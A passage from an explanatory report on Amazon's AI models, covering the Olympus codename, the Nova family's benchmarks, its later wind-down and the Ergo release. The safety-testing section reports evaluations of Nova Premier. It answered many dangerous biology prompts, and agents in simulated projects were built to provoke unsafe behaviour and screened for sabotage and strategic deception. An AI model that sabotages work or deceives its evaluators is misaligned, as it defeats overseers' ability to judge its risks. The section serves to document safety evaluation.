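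It is reasonable to infer that Metis was merged with Alexa+. The projects shared staff and technology, and a separate chatbot would have added little to a browser-based Alexa that can look things up and control the lights. Amazon also had a commercial reason to favor Alexa. In June 2024, Bank of America analysts estimated that a paid version could add $600 million in sales if a tenth of active users signed up, GeekWire reported. That autumn, Jassy told investors that the next generation of assistants would be better at "taking actions", and that they could imagine Amazon "being pretty good at that with Alexa", as quoted in Del Rey's *Amazon's CEO dropped a big hint* (2024).

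But the new Alexa was a separate project from Metis. Amazon had demonstrated the new Alexa nine months before the Metis report, Business Insider treated the two as separate, and the new Alexa had its own codename, Banyan, in the leaked documents of late 2024. Alexa+ also relies partly on Claude, while the only model reported for Metis was Olympus. Amazon may have moved parts of Metis into Alexa+, turned some of the work into the Nova website, or dropped the project after the September date passed.

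## Did Olympus become Amazon Nova?

Olympus probably became Amazon Nova, but Amazon has never said so. The team reportedly building Olympus released Nova within days of a report that Olympus was about to appear. Nova could also process video, as Olympus reportedly could. The only published confirmation comes from an analyst firm that named no source.

### The report of November 27, 2024

According to Christy's *Amazon develops video AI model, The Information reports*, a Reuters summary of The Information's article, customers would be able to find a scene in their footage, such as a winning basketball shot, by describing it to Olympus in words. One person familiar with the matter predicted that Olympus would debut at re:Invent. Amazon did not respond to Reuters's request for comment.

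The Decoder relayed reports that the model could identify when a basketball left a player's hand and estimate the ball's path, work that human analysts usually do. It could also reportedly help inspect underwater drilling equipment for corrosion or leaks. The Information's sources said Amazon emphasized video to make up for weaknesses in handling text and complex problems, where it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic.

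The report did not make clear whether Olympus could generate video or only understand it, as GZERO Media's *Amazon is set to announce its newest AI model* pointed out.

### What Amazon launched six days later

On December 3, 2024, Jassy presented Nova at re:Invent. Micro, Lite and Pro, which all generate text, became available through Bedrock that day. Amazon also launched models for generating images and video, and announced a larger text model, Premier, for 2025.

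| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Text | Text | 128,000 tokens |
| Lite | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 tokens, or 30 minutes of video |
| Pro | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 tokens, or 30 minutes of video |
| Premier (2025) | Text, images, video | Text | 1 million tokens, or 90 minutes of video |
| Canvas | Text, images | Images | |
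| Reel | Text, with or without an image | Six-second videos | |

Amazon's technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), describes the training in general terms. Amazon first trained the text models on a mixture of text and other media, with data from more than 200 languages, then fine-tuned them, partly on people's preferences between answers. Amazon did not disclose the models' parameter counts, so outsiders cannot directly compare their sizes with those reported for Olympus.

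In the launch benchmarks, Pro was close to the leading models but behind Claude. Amazon (2024) reported that Pro matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on 17 of 20 benchmarks and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16 of 21, but the newest Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 9 of 20. Lite did better against its competitor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, matching or beating it on 10 of 12.

Amazon defined "as well as" generously, counting two models as equal whenever the 95 percent confidence intervals around their scores overlapped. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Pro scored 76.6 (±1.2) and Claude scored 78.3 (±1.1). Those ranges just overlap, so the result counts as a tie even though Claude scored higher.

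| Test | Nova Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.9 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 61.7 | 70.4 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 81.5 | 61.7 |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 100 | 57 |

Amazon ran Claude's GPQA and TextVQA tests itself, and its comparison has no video scores for Claude. On VATEX, a video captioning benchmark, Nova Pro scored 77.8 to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 64.6, and on a second video test the two were level. This roughly fits The Information's account that Amazon was stronger on video than on hard reasoning.

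Amazon put more emphasis on price, saying that Micro, Lite and Pro cost at least 75 percent less than the best models in their respective classes on Bedrock. Del Rey (2024) reports in *Amazon's new AI cloud strategy is ripped straight from the e-commerce playbook* that lower cost was the first feature listed on Jassy's slides. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, ran a quick test and found Nova competitive with Google's Gemini models on price and performance. That was a good result for a cloud company selling to businesses, but it was not the reported goal of outperforming Claude by mid-2024.

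At the launch, AWS said Premier was still in training, and Amazon promised it for the first quarter of 2025. It was late, and Thompson dates its release to April 30. Amazon intended Premier for complex reasoning and for distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller, cheaper one.

### How strong is the link?

The same organization developed Olympus and Nova. Nova's technical report lists its author as Amazon Artificial General Intelligence, the team Heath had described as training Olympus. In a December 2025 message to staff, published by Amazon, Jassy credited Prasad with leading the creation of Nova. Work on Olympus therefore likely fed into Nova, but they were not necessarily the same model, since Prasad had reportedly planned four text models in late 2023.

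The timing also fits. If Olympus was not Nova, Amazon had two models that could process video nearly ready in the same week, announced one and never released the other. A change of name is a simpler explanation, though two separate models are possible. The argument would be stronger if the earlier prediction of a December 2023 announcement had come true.

Video understanding is the most specific match. Lite and Pro were the first models on Bedrock that could understand video. In *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* (Goldman, 2024), Prasad said that the Prime Video team wanted to use this ability to recap seasons of shows. A model that can summarize an episode has some of the abilities needed to find a particular shot. But Amazon's launch announcement did not mention tracking basketballs or inspecting drilling equipment, and Google's Gemini could already process video, so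 the match is a general ability that other companies' models also had.

If the 2023 and 2024 reports described different models, as SiliconANGLE thought possible, Nova could be the Olympus of November 2024 and have little in common with the one Reuters wrote about a year earlier. Olympus may also have changed over a shorter period. At the launch, Jassy said that Amazon's frontier models had made "a tremendous amount of progress in the last four to five months", according to GeekWire. Employees had reportedly been testing Metis on Olympus in June, before most of that progress.

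The only explicit confirmation is in theCUBE Research's *Reinventing AI*, an analysis of Jassy's keynote. The firm first argued that Nova seemed separate from Olympus and broader than a rebranding. It later added a one-sentence update saying it "has confirmed that Nova is the result of what was codenamed Olympus", but did not say who had confirmed this. The firm belongs to the same company as SiliconANGLE and follows AWS closely, so it may well have asked someone who knew, and it was correcting its earlier view. Even so, "the result of" could mean a new name for a finished model or the eventual product of a project that changed along the way.

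Neither Amazon nor Prasad appears to have publicly confirmed that Olympus became Nova, and no reporter appears to have published a sourced account of the name change. Prasad told Goldman that the Nova name signaled a new and very different generation of models, but her article does not connect the name with Olympus. The Olympus project probably led to Nova, but the evidence does not show which Nova model, if any, had the reported two trillion or 470 billion parameters.

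### The estimate of 470 billion parameters for Premier

Thompson's page seems to fill that gap by giving Premier about 470 billion parameters, which matches the former Alexa scientist's figure. If the two figures were independent, their agreement would be good evidence that the scientist had Premier in mind.

They probably aren't independent. Thompson labels all his Nova sizes as estimates based on benchmark scores, and the same page quotes the scientist's figure from Fortune. He may have worked out 470 billion separately, but he doesn't show how, so he could have started from Fortune's number. The page is dated December 2024, when Premier was still in training and had no published scores, though he kept updating it until January 2026 and may have made or revised the estimate later. Further down, his timeline lists "Amazon Nova Premier 470B" as released, which makes the estimate look like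 a specification.

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of a model's size. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, with a published size of 90 billion parameters, scored almost the same as Nova Pro on GPQA and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Thompson estimates that Pro also has about 90 billion parameters. But on MATH, Pro scored 76.6 and the Llama model scored 68.0. Better data, longer training or distillation can raise a model's scores without adding parameters, and Amazon has not published enough about Nova's training to correct for these factors.

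### Safety testing

Amazon has published safety evaluations of Nova models, but nobody has published one for a model called Olympus, even though employees were reportedly using a chatbot that ran on it.

The fullest evaluation is *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, all from Amazon, tested Premier under the company's Frontier Model Safety Framework, which sets limits for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research. A model crosses the weapons limit if it could guide a non-expert to produce and deploy such a weapon reliably, well beyond what public sources allow. Amazon can deploy a model that crosses a limit only with suitable safeguards. The team concluded that Premier crossed none of the limits and was safe to release.

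Some of the detailed results are less reassuring. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave Premier 120 prompts about biology. The model refused 17 percent, partly deflected another 18 percent and answered the other 78 prompts directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model definitely should not answer, and the paper gives a failure rate of 61 percent on such prompts. The experts rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys called its analysis limited and exploratory, and concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

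Premier showed more cybersecurity knowledge than Pro but was no better at capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. It unpacked a compressed program and found the text inside, but in several harder puzzles it described a correct attack without completing it. Krishna and colleagues attribute this largely to safety training, but lack of skill could explain it just as well, and in at least one puzzle a content filter interrupted the model. Because Premier was tested with its safeguards on, the results are weaker evidence of what it could do without them.

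METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the tests of AI research. It rescored Premier's work on six machine learning tasks and found that every solution failed to run or fell well short of the reference solution. Amazon also put copies of each model into simulated team projects designed to provoke unsafe behavior. Automated judges flagged 32.2 percent of Premier's agents and 17.4 percent of Pro's, though Amazon found on review that none had crossed a critical threshold. METR saw no sabotage or strategic deception, but it recommended repeating some tests with the filters off because the filters might have hidden problems.

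So the evidence for Premier's safety comes mostly from tests that Amazon chose and ran, with outside review of two of the three areas. The evaluation appeared in July 2025, over two months after the release, although Amazon may have finished the tests earlier. METR later reviewed a newer model in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) and again found that it did not cross the AI research threshold, relying mainly on results Amazon had supplied. These findings apply to Olympus only if it was one of the models tested, and Amazon has not disclosed whether it was.

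### From Nova to Ergo

A year after its launch, Nova had not caught up with the leading labs' models. *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* (Heath, 2025) reported that in late November 2025 it stood 79th on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Prasad told Heath that "None of these benchmarks are real" and argued that a fair comparison would require every developer to use the same training data and keep the test questions out of it. His objection is reasonable for fixed tests, because a model can score well on questions it has already seen, but LMArena's users supply their own questions. Amazon had also relied heavily on fixed tests when it launched Nova.

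On December 2, 2025, Amazon (2025) introduced four new models and a service called Nova Forge, which lets companies add their own data early in a Nova model's training. SiliconANGLE's *AWS expands Nova foundation models, adds multimodal support* (2025) describes the basic model, Nova 2 Lite, as able to reason about text, images and video at low cost. Two weeks later, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announced that Prasad was leaving. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, called the news somewhat surprising because Prasad had just been promoting Nova 2. His successor, DeSantis, also took charge of Amazon's custom chips, and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, became head of frontier model research.

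In June 2026, DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, and that he hoped to change this within a year. Nova 2 still had roughly 50,000 customers, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On July 28, 2026, 15 months after Nova Premier's release, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026) attributes the story to people familiar with the matter and lists Premier, Reel, Canvas and another high-end model, Omni, among those affected. Existing customers could keep using them, but Amazon would no longer prioritize developing them. In The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, a spokesperson denied that Amazon was retreating and said AI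 models remained among the company's most important work. Amazon kept Nova 2 Lite and Forge, and moved resources to Abbeel's group.

The group's first big release was Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own hardware and modify it, subject to Amazon's license. It is a mixture of experts with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, attributes those figures to AWS.

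Ergo appears to be the first of Amazon's flagship models with an official size, though the size of an earlier Amazon language model, AlexaTM 20B from 2022, was known from its name. Hamilton's slide also gave a model's size but didn't name the model. At 1.1 trillion parameters, Ergo is just over half the size that Reuters reported for Olympus. Ergo is a mixture of experts, but it came three years later from a reorganized group, so its design isn't evidence that Olympus was one too.

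DeSantis said at the launch that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close (quoted in Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). The gap varied by test. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 74.2 percent on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and just behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's own software engineering tasks, which it had kept out of the training data, Ergo beat every other open-weight model but scored 65.4, compared with 85.3 for Opus 5.5. The gap was widest on long tasks, where Ergo completed 20.5 percent and Fable 5.2 72.6 percent.
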